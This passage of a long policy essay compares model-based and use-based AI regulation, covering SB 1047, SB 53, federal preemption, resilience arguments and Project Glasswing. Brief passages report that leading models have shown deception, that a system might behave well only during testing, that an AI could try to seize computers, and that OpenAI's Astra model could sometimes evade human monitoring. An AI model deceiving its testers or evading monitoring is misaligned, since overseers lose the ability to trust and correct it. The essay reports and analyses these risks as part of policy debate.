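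Lee proposed regulating systems instead, meaning finished products that contain a model. He asked readers to imagine a legislator in 1984 who required Intel to certify that its chips posed no unreasonable risk. The same image sensor can go into an ordinary phone or a hidden camera, so it makes sense to regulate the device. Similarly, to judge whether an AI product is safe, a regulator needs to know who it is for, whether it can act in the physical world, and whether a person checks its decisions.

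This would work for self-driving cars and medical apps, whose makers want to sell them legally, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who downloads an open model and builds his own system without asking for approval. One of Lee's readers similarly argued that regulating finished systems may be too late once a developer has released the weights, and that if AI might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, governments should control its components more like fissile material. The choice between Lee's proposal and SB 1047 therefore depends a good deal on how dangerous one expects the models to become.

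Lee also noticed that the bill's supporters chose their arguments to suit the audience. Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, seemed mainly concerned that AI could disempower or kill everyone. Wiener talked more about hackers, perhaps because he expected legislators to find the larger danger far-fetched. Hendrycks may well have believed both arguments. But if choosing a convenient argument is a sign of bad faith, it counts against supporters of AI laws as well as opponents.

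### Why use-based rules can cost more

Use-based rules leave developers alone, but Dean Ball, a libertarian-minded critic of SB 1047, thinks they could be much heavier than rules on models. Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, which he wrote the day after the veto, welcomes Newsom's decision but warns against regulating uses instead. Legislators tend to say they will regulate only "high stakes" uses, then define these so broadly that they include housing, education, jobs, credit and health care. A business may then have to assess and document each new use of AI, whether or not the paperwork protects anybody. Ball says would-be contractors with the State of California already had to document all their uses of generative AI.

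A use-based law can cost more in total than a model-based one, even if it costs each business little, because it can cover many more businesses. To take invented figures, a model-based law that costs each of five developers $5 million a year would cost $25 million in total, while a use-based law that costs each of 200,000 employers, lenders and clinics $2,000 a year would cost $400 million. A use-based law aimed only at mortgage lenders would be far cheaper. But broad rules on use are a problem for Perault, because many start-ups use AI models without training large ones, so they would be exempt from SB 1047 but would have to comply with the rules on use. He would answer that he wants governments to enforce existing laws, not to require impact assessments. That position is consistent, but it offers little for the harms that existing law fails to prevent.

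Ball suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces and working on audits, whistleblower protection or transparency. California did something similar a year later.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on powerful AI models. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the report strongly emphasized transparency, and Wiener amended another of his bills, SB 53, to match. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

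Since January 2026, SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), has required the most advanced developers to publish their safety plans and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers. It does not ban risky releases or require an independent audit. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. The new law is still a model-based law about disasters, since it deals with "foreseeable and material" risks of catastrophe, and it keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that Newsom had criticised.

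New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares the two as signs of where US policy on the most powerful models may be heading. As passed, New York's bill was tougher because it would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to largely follow California's law, which has no such ban.

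The use-based argument may have helped delay and weaken California's regulation of frontier models. Newsom cited a version of the argument in his official reasons for the veto. California then went 15 months longer without a law on frontier models, and the one it eventually passed still regulated models but demanded less. Newsom may have had other reasons for the veto. Companies lobbied him, and Lee reports that he had voiced concern about the effect on open models a few days earlier.

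### Overriding the states

Opponents of state AI laws also asked Congress for preemption, a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision that July by 99 votes to 1.

Perault said that a16z had supported this moratorium. He was speaking in a16z's *Who Regulates AI?*, a conversation with Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal and policy officer, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law. The firm argues that states should police harmful uses within their borders, while Congress should decide any rules on how companies build models. Otherwise, it says, one large state could set the rules for the whole country. Frazier compared this to letting California redesign the engine of every American car.

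California has come fairly close to doing that. For decades it set its own limits on car exhaust, and manufacturers changed their engines to meet them. But a federal law gave it special permission to do so, which supports Frazier's view that Congress should decide. Fifty different sets of rules for training the same model would also be wasteful. Congress, however, had passed no such rules. Perault said that federal inaction does not change what a state may do, and he may be right about the Constitution. Politically, though, the argument then works like the claim that other countries should cut emissions first, because it gives each legislature that might act a reason to leave the job to another.

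The moratorium also fits badly with the slogan, because it would have blocked many state rules on particular uses of AI, including Colorado's rules on lending. It exempted laws that treat AI like everything else, such as ordinary fraud law. Frazier, too, named Colorado's law among those he thought went too far. He had a reason to object, since the law puts duties on developers as well as on the businesses that use their systems. Still, someone who tells states to regulate uses and then opposes the best-known state law on uses should be able to name another they support, and Frazier did give some examples, such as rules on how doctors and schools use AI.

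Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. It also called for a legislative proposal for Congress, since a president can't cancel state laws alone. The order singled out Colorado's law, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination could force models to give false answers. The administration evidently objected to more than rules about how companies build models.

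### The debate since May 2026

The American debate changed quickly in May 2026, after the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5. *The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier, 2026) reports that the institute found even an unsophisticated attacker could use them to carry out extensive cyberattacks. Both companies withheld general access. The White House, which had favoured spreading AI as fast as possible, began to consider reviewing models before their release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a process like the one for approving medicines.

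These events made part of the earlier case for regulating uses out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited research which found that open models added little risk in one area of cybersecurity, the automated search for vulnerabilities, but that research was about much weaker models. But they had also recommended testing models to get early warning of what attackers could soon do, so that defenders could prepare, and the British tests provided that warning. The companies then gave defenders more time by holding back the models, which no rule about use could have done.

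Frazier responded by asking Congress to create a mandatory vetting process for powerful models. This is good evidence that he was sincere when he objected to state rules on the ground that model development was a matter for Congress. He still supported resilience, but he noted that many owners of hospitals, dams and other infrastructure run old systems that they can't repair, and he wanted safeguards on release so that these institutions could keep pace. We can test a16z's sincerity in a similar way, by seeing whether it supports a serious federal law on models now that Congress has several to choose from.

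The proposals since then mostly combine preemption with federal duties for developers:

| Proposal | Duties on developers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, House draft, June 2026 | Audits of leading developers twice a year | Suspends laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, House bill, July 2026 | Independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, depending on the developer's size | Sets uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules |
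| Senate negotiations, September 2026 | Designing products to prevent catastrophic risks; the government could block an unsafe model | Overrides state AI laws |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the June draft. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that unions and consumer groups also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI. The draft also contained a measure for adaptation. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that it would have extended, until 2035, a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats.

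In July, the sponsors turned the parts on audits and transparency into a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Obernolte promised to focus oversight on "the largest developers and most advanced models" (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Obernolte, a Republican, was now proposing a national approach close to the one Newsom had criticised in SB 1047.

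The Senate talks went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that senators were considering letting the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to appeal in federal court. Ted Cruz, a Republican who had championed the 2025 moratorium, was one of the three senators leading the talks. By mid-September, the senators had published no bill text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

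None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026, so California's law remains in force and New York's is due to take effect in January 2027. Model-based rules have still gained support in Washington. In 2025 the main federal proposal would have suspended the states' rules and replaced them with almost nothing. A year later, leading Republicans were discussing giving the federal government a power over model releases that neither state's law contains.

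### How far the climate comparison goes

Calls to regulate uses resemble the adapt-instead argument because both move the work, and much of the cost, away from the source of the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor openly acknowledge this, writing that defences away from the model "impose a great cost on the rest of society". They think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of that cost, but say the law has no way to make them. A hospital that replaces its old computers because of new AI models is in much the same position as a town that builds a sea wall because of other people's emissions.

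The closest match comes from a16z's campaign against SB 1047. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), Anjney Midha, then a partner at the firm, argued for "zero liability at the model layer" and for more investment in AI that defends against attacks. He recommended defence instead of duties on developers. But he also dismissed many fears about AI safety as science fiction, which puts him nearer to the Cato Institute's "lukewarming" bloggers than to Indur Goklany, who was willing to assume severe damage.

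The comparison fails in other ways. AI models usually cause harm through a person's actions, and the law can deter that person but not a storm surge. Bernardi and colleagues class criminal penalties as adaptation, but a penalty that deters a fraud prevents the harm. Some people who favour use-based rules want more of this kind of prevention. Perault suggested training prosecutors and helping agencies share information about AI crimes, and Lekas praised state laws against intimate deepfakes. If they also support the budgets and prosecutions needed to enforce such laws, calling their position a delay argument would be unfair.

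Deterrence works less well when nobody intends the harm. SB 1047 covered disasters caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would have been a serious crime. The user in such a case may have given an innocent instruction and broken no law. As companies hand more work to AI agents, rules aimed at criminals will cover a smaller share of the danger, and legislators will have to decide how much care to require from the businesses that run the agents and the developers that built them.

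## The scholarly case for AI resilience over restriction

Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, which gives readers a reason to distrust its arguments against rules on model developers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who argued that safety is not a property of models, have no evident commercial stake and reach a similar conclusion. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and argue that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. They want resilience to be the main strategy against catastrophic risks. They also tell policymakers to reject "nonproliferation", which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open models.

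Narayanan and Kapoor's position is closer to the adapt-instead argument than that of Bernardi and colleagues, who want adaptation to complement restriction. But Narayanan and Kapoor still support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which put duties on AI companies.

### One chokepoint or many defences

Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons partly because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to make. In a sequel that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no such bottleneck. The main techniques are well known, and rival states can match the best models within months. A government that relied on restriction would have to keep extending it, first to open models and then perhaps to paid access and the movement of researchers. One breakthrough that made training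 much cheaper could still make these restrictions ineffective, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared for it.

Resilience spreads defences across society. If an attacker has to get past an email filter, a trained employee and well-maintained software, and each independently stops 80% of attacks, only 0.8% of attacks succeed. A single control that stops 95% of attacks lets 5% through. Real defences are less independent, because a hospital with a poor email filter probably has old software too. The same arithmetic supports some restriction. If limits on access stopped half of all attackers from getting a capable model, they would halve whatever risk the other defences left.

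Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical evidence comes from computer security. When self-spreading programs called worms caused billions of dollars of damage, software companies improved browsers and operating systems, tested their code automatically and paid people who reported flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Anyone could download some of the testing tools, which have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems.

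These tools are only a partial precedent, because finding a flaw is one step in an attack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's work with selected defenders, cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. The older tools left most of that work to a skilled person. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that the earlier transition was painful, since for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They think government action might have reduced the harm.

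### Which restrictions go too far

In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable risks justify "extraordinary" government action. In their view, an intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger the justification it needs.

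By this test, a law letting federal officials block unsafe models, which senators discussed in September 2026, would have the first two features but not the third. Controls on explosives also have the first two, since they restrict honest buyers and sellers to stop a few bombers, yet few people consider them excessive. The test is therefore a good way to decide how much justification a policy needs, but it can't show that a particular restriction on AI is unjustified.

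The essay also cites the American government's attempts to control encryption in the 1990s. Officials limited exports of encryption software, proposed a way for the government to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later officials undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This is a good example of a government underestimating the drawbacks of a restriction. But encryption mostly protects the person using it, while a model that can break into computers is useful to attackers as well as defenders.

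Kapoor and Narayanan accept some milder measures. They think testing models before release could give defenders more time, and they call export controls on AI chips a modest intervention, though they doubt the controls can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. They ask people who want stricter measures to say where they would stop. That is a fair request, and legislators could answer it by writing the limits into the law.

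### The defences, and why governments neglect them

Narayanan and Kapoor sorted resilience policies into four groups in 2025. They expect the first three to help whatever happens to AI.

| Group | Examples | If AI became very hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Building knowledge and capacity | Research on AI risks, transparency rules, more technical experts in government | Still useful |
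| Preparing for particular harms | Early warnings, incident reports, incentives for software makers to use AI in defence | Still useful |
| Spreading AI and control over it | Open models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | Might make control harder |

The sequel is more specific. Against cyberattacks, it recommends using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which can't do this work themselves. It also recommends extending rewards for reporting flaws beyond technology companies' products. Against biological attacks, it recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, so that governments can find the gaps before attackers do. Most of these measures would also stop attackers who don't use AI.

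Governments have done little to build resilience, and Kapoor and Narayanan offer a political explanation. Resilience requires legislators to fund it, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and utilities to act on what they are told. The American government is bad at such work because too many people can block or delay it. A president can restrict AI companies much more easily, and voters may find that satisfying because the companies create the risk.

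This explanation is plausible, but it weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's recommendation. If Congress is too gridlocked to pay for resilience, telling it to reject restriction may leave the country with neither. Federal disaster grants had a similar problem, since even a programme backed by good evidence depended on each new administration. They reply that governments need to get better at ordinary policymaking anyway, because AI won't be the last technology to raise these questions. They also predict that governments that don't invest in resilience will be forced into restrictions that cost more and work less well.

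*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives governments a self-interested reason to pay for resilience. Brian Jackson, who works at the research organisation RAND, expects frequent AI accidents even if everyone takes precautions, because companies are connecting AI agents to systems so complex that small failures combine in unforeseen ways. A country that adopts AI later but has fewer costly accidents could therefore be better off than the country that built the technology first. His argument for resilience holds under almost any set of rules, so it is not a reason to reject restriction.

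### The adaptation buffer

Even if powerful AI is bound to spread, it takes time to spread. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer begins when the most advanced models show what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when attackers can get a model with those capabilities. Society can use that time to strengthen its defences.

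Toner distinguishes between two policy goals. One is to keep track of the most advanced models, whatever they can do. These require enormous computing clusters, so controls on chips may work. The other is to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, away from terrorists. This is much harder because the cost of achieving a fixed ability keeps falling. She compares it to a world in which each new bomb design needs less uranium than the last, until inspectors have to worry about anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

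Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of maths, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. The table applies these rates to a task that costs $100,000 when a model can first do it.

| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After three years |
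|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (*The Price of Progress* (2025), low end) | $20,000 | $4,000 | $800 |
| 10-fold (the same study, high end) | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | about $7,700 | about $600 | about $45 |

At any of these rates, a restriction that relies on the task being expensive won't last long. A criminal gang that can't spend $100,000 on an attack can probably spend $600. But the falling cost is also discouraging for anyone who relies on adaptation. If a hospital takes three years to replace its old computers and starts when the attack costs $100,000, it may finish when the attack costs $45. The cost of scanning the hospital's software for flaws should fall about as fast, but the cost of new machines and the staff to install them will not.

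The cost of reaching a new level of performance also falls unevenly. Roodman and Bye found that it drops about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Defenders therefore lose their advantage fastest at the start, when they have had the least time to prepare.

These are prices for running models on benchmarks. One of the benchmarks is a multiple-choice science exam that includes biology, but none measures hacking or laboratory skill. A low price also doesn't help an attacker if every model that can do the task refuses to. How long the buffer lasts therefore depends on when somebody publishes an open model with the same ability or steals a closed one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the most advanced models. In *23 low-regret recommendations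 for AI policy* (2026), Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and their colleagues estimate that open and Chinese models lag by around eight months. They expected Chinese organisations to be able to make wide use of a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases of new capabilities, and researchers can forecast dangerous abilities earlier, for example by testing whether a model helps novices with laboratory work. She acknowledges that delaying releases is a restriction, but she objects to trying to permanently stop a capability from spreading, which she thinks would be invasive and ineffective.

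### Attackers can move faster than defenders

Rapid progress could make the buffer too short to be useful. Fist and colleagues report that AI's cybersecurity abilities double roughly every five months. At that rate, the abilities of the most advanced models roughly triple during an eight-month lag, so defenders who have just dealt with one model already face a much stronger one. Toner says that if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she wouldn't like our chances.

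Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay that AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit much from electricity, since owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Slow adoption may be reassuring about jobs, but it makes resilience harder, because hospitals are slow to adopt new technology, including defences, and criminal gangs are not. The 2026 essay concedes that an attacker can do harm without going through this slow adoption.

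A better reply from advocates of resilience is that speed is a problem for restriction too. If restriction delays the spread of a capability by only a few months, people need to use those months to prepare. Defenders can also get the newest models before attackers do, and many of the proposed defences, such as DNA screening, don't have to wait for any particular model. This is a strong argument for starting on resilience early, but a much weaker one against restriction, because a few extra months are worth more when defenders are short of time.

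In biology, the attacker may have a lasting advantage. Fist and colleagues argue that attackers are limited mainly by knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders are limited mainly by physical resources such as vaccine factories, so better AI would help attackers more. Kapoor and Narayanan again reply that attackers also need materials and practical skill.

The two sides disagree most about practical skill. Fist and colleagues say AI's measured effect on novices was not significant as of mid-2025, but newer models have kept improving on tests of laboratory troubleshooting. If that continues, skill will become a weaker barrier and attackers will be limited mainly by what they can buy. DNA screening would then matter even more, as would finding suppliers that don't do it.

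### When recovery is impossible

Resilience includes recovering from harm, but a new vaccine does nothing for people who have already died in a pandemic. Critics of relying on resilience can fairly say that a society should not plan to recover from a pandemic it could prevent.

Narayanan and Kapoor's broad definition of resilience answers part of this criticism, because it includes reducing the chance that a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, causes any harm. They also argue that relying on restriction is a gamble, because the approach works only if the restrictions never fail.

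They resist the usual argument for precaution, which multiplies the size of a disaster by its probability. They argue that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

The first point is right about the estimates, but it doesn't favour either policy. A government that leaves models unrestricted is also acting on a judgement about the risk, even if it doesn't write down a number. The second point has a similar weakness, because a pandemic started with the help of an open model would also kill people who had reasonably objected to the model's release. Narayanan and Kapoor are more persuasive in preferring policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Three of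 their four groups of resilience policies pass that test, but by their own account, spreading open models might not.

### AI systems that resist control

The case for resilience is weakest if the danger comes from the AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out a collision. The comparison supports more research, but it doesn't show that people should wait for the results before preparing, since a 2% chance of a serious impact would be worth preparing for if the measurements took years.

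Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that companies would notice a dangerous system early. Companies would never give a more important job to a robot that robbed a shop when told to fetch paperclips quickly. This is convincing for clumsy systems, but a system that behaved well only during testing would pass every early trial. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception.

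Stronger cyber defences would also help against an AI system trying to seize computers, because it would meet the same obstacles as a human hacker. But Toner, who otherwise prefers adaptation, excludes this risk from her argument. She writes that people have long experience of criminals using dangerous tools but none of machines more capable than themselves. Anyone who thinks such machines will probably arrive soon has a good reason to want restriction, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about criminals.

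### Strategies that combine the two

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will do, but governments will have to oversee them because of their military uses, and suitable institutions take years to build.

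The measures they recommend would give governments information and expertise. Developers would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive test results in confidence, independent auditors would check them, and the law would protect employees who report dangers. Legislators could also pass rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs. Winter and Bullock think such measures would barely slow innovation. They describe one abandoned federal reporting rule as requiring about five companies to send an email every few months. That description leaves out the work of protecting the information once officials have it.

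They also want rules that officials can update. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of $100 million in training costs. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an advanced model built on an earlier one whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than a legislature, although voters have less control over an agency.

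Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount on this preparation, arguing that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. That reasoning would justify nearly every proposal, so it doesn't help a government choose between them. The plan also leaves open when to start regulating. Bullock (2026) acknowledges that libertarians may see it as giving the government a tool and trusting it not to invent reasons to use it. People worried about catastrophe fear instead that officials will wait for proof and get it too late. Agreeing in advance on what would trigger regulation would reassure both groups somewhat.

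Fist and colleagues go further towards restriction. They found 23 policies that would be cheap or useful even if their fears about rapidly improving AI proved wrong. The list includes $80 million a year for detecting new pathogens, stockpiles of respirators, and at least $84 million a year for the federal centre that tests AI models. It also includes tighter export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. They think these controls, together with better protection against theft and copying, could extend the American lead over China from about eight months to more than two years.

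That would lengthen the buffer considerably, but only if American companies didn't publish equally capable open models in the meantime. Fist and colleagues also want governments to prepare for "pacing", in which companies would move people and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work and defence if AI began to automate its own development dangerously fast. Fist and colleagues are not yet sure that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks.

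They also write that if software had been much more secure at the start of 2026, the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable might not have led the US government to restrict its deployment. Better defences would let a country release more capable models at the same risk, just as good sea walls reduce the damage from each degree of warming.

### How well defenders kept up in 2026

Project Glasswing provides the best evidence so far on how fast people can adapt. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public and gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their own software first. Anthropic says it and these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier model.

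Progress was much slower in open-source software, which many companies use but volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75, or about 14%. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

The 14% figure probably understates how well the maintainers were doing, because many had only just received the reports and Anthropic may have missed some unannounced repairs. But the company agrees that the delay reflects a real problem, and says that fixing flaws now limits progress more than finding them does. Businesses using another Anthropic tool on their own code fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The difference suggests that adaptation can be fast where someone has the staff and authority for it, which is why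 Kapoor and Narayanan worry about schools and hospitals.

Anthropic supplied most of these figures and has an interest in making its model look powerful. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objects that the company won't release the details, finds the small number of repairs suspicious, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Some outside data do show a surge. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Companies usually disclose a flaw after fixing it, so many of these had probably been fixed, but each customer still has to install the update.

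Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Such polls can miss a small increase, and they would not detect a break-in at a power company that customers never heard about.

Reports of attacks using AI did increase. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database, lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The AI carried out at least part of the attack with some independence in 13 of the 80 cases in 2025 and 79 of the 177 in 2026. The database counts published reports, so some of the rise may come from investigators looking harder for AI.

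Defenders had a head start only while Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, so none of this tests resilience without restriction. In June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations, but most hospitals and small utilities still had none. The larger repairs will also take much longer than one buffer. Fist and colleagues propose a three-year national effort to find and fix flaws in open-source code, and a project to rewrite the most important of it in a safer programming language by 2030. If open models stay about eight months behind, attackers will have had several new generations of them by then.

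## What AI companies say and what they pay for

When Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, it helped others adapt to a danger its own model had increased. It also kept the model from the public, combining adaptation with restriction. Other AI companies and their investors have made different choices. If they used adaptation the way some oil companies did, their leaders would tell the public that society will cope, and they would spend money to block rules.

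### What Sam Altman thinks society can adapt to

In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to repeating Rex Tillerson's words when he wrote that "people are capable of adapting to almost anything". He expected the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to feel "impressive but manageable".

He was writing mainly about economic change. He thought whole classes of jobs would disappear but the world would become rich enough to afford new policies, and he pointed out that people had found new work after the Industrial Revolution. Like Tillerson's history of human adaptation, the claim about new work is true of societies but not of everyone in them. British wages lagged behind output for decades, and many hand weavers never again earned as much as they once had.

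Altman suggested that developers should first solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act on what people want over the long term. Only then should they make superintelligence cheap and widely available, within "broad bounds" set by society. His claim that society "adapts quickly" is about this second stage. He used it to argue against leaving superintelligence to one company or country, not to argue for leaving AI unrestricted.

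The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched its Astra model although the model could sometimes evade human monitoring. Astra is not superintelligence, so the launch doesn't break a promise, but it shows that OpenAI is willing to release powerful models before it has solved alignment.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries about catastrophic risk, objected that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine. Mowshowitz thinks things will go badly by default. Even a writer who favours rapid growth warned, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, that Altman was "hardly a disinterested observer".

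Altman had used adaptation differently in 2023, as a reason for OpenAI to release a series of increasingly powerful systems. He argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to adapt and "to put regulation in place". It is hard to prepare for a system that nobody outside the company has used. But defenders can learn a lot from a limited release, like the one Anthropic chose for Mythos, without attackers getting the same model.

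Altman came closest to arguing that society should adapt to AI's harms instead of preventing them in October 2026. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He would not give these up for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. This time he was arguing against restricting AI to one laboratory that would share out the gains, an idea based on the view that AI is too dangerous to be widely held. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the rules Anthropic wanted would apply only to the most advanced models.

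Altman made an exception for the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI. His position is therefore roughly that people should live with misuse and prevent loss of control. Living with misuse is reasonable for scams, but a pandemic started with a model's help would also be misuse, and few people would accept one in exchange for wide access.

### Yann LeCun's jet engines

Tillerson called climate change an engineering problem, and Yann LeCun said nearly the same about AI safety in 2023. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, was then Meta's chief AI scientist. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he said nobody in 1960 would have been stupid enough to build the first transatlantic jet and fly a thousand people across the ocean without testing it. Engineers took decades to make airliners safe, and he thought they could also design AI systems incapable of violating their guardrails.

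Tillerson meant engineering that protects people from a changed climate, while LeCun meant engineering that stops AI from being dangerous in the first place, which is prevention. LeCun was closer to Tillerson when he defended Meta's open models. He compared AI to the printing press, which also helped people spread disinformation, and said its benefits were so great that "you might want to live with those risks".

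Aviation shows that a dangerous technology can be made safe, but it is a poor precedent for leaving one unregulated. TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers. Regulators also certify each new airliner before it carries passengers. LeCun seems to accept some of this, since *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of a conference session, reports that he compared AI to aviation as a technology made safe by careful engineering and regulation.

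However, he also used jets to argue against acting early. According to Gizmodo, he told the Financial Times that regulating AI then would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. He told the BBC that he was not against regulation, but 21st Century Chronicle reports that he wanted separate rules for each application, a form of use-based regulation.

An argument for waiting depends on the danger being far off. LeCun said in 2023 that talk of cyberattacks and lethal pathogens made with open models reminded him of James Bond villains. Reports of hacking with AI have since become common. Not all of the attacks involved open models, but his dismissal of cyberattacks now looks mistaken. LeCun acknowledged to TIME that there was "no question working at Meta colors my opinion".

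### Do AI companies gain by frightening people?

AI executives now warn about their products at least as often as they reassure the public. In September 2026 Altman told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". Four days later he told the same reporter that this was the best time to start a company. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* points out that the two claims are compatible and that OpenAI needs people to believe both.

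In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril argues that the warnings serve the companies. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. He starts with the tobacco executives who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in 1953 and decided to respond to evidence against smoking by asking for more research. In his account, AI executives do the reverse by talking about machines that might wipe out civilisation. He says this makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggests that only the companies can handle the technology.

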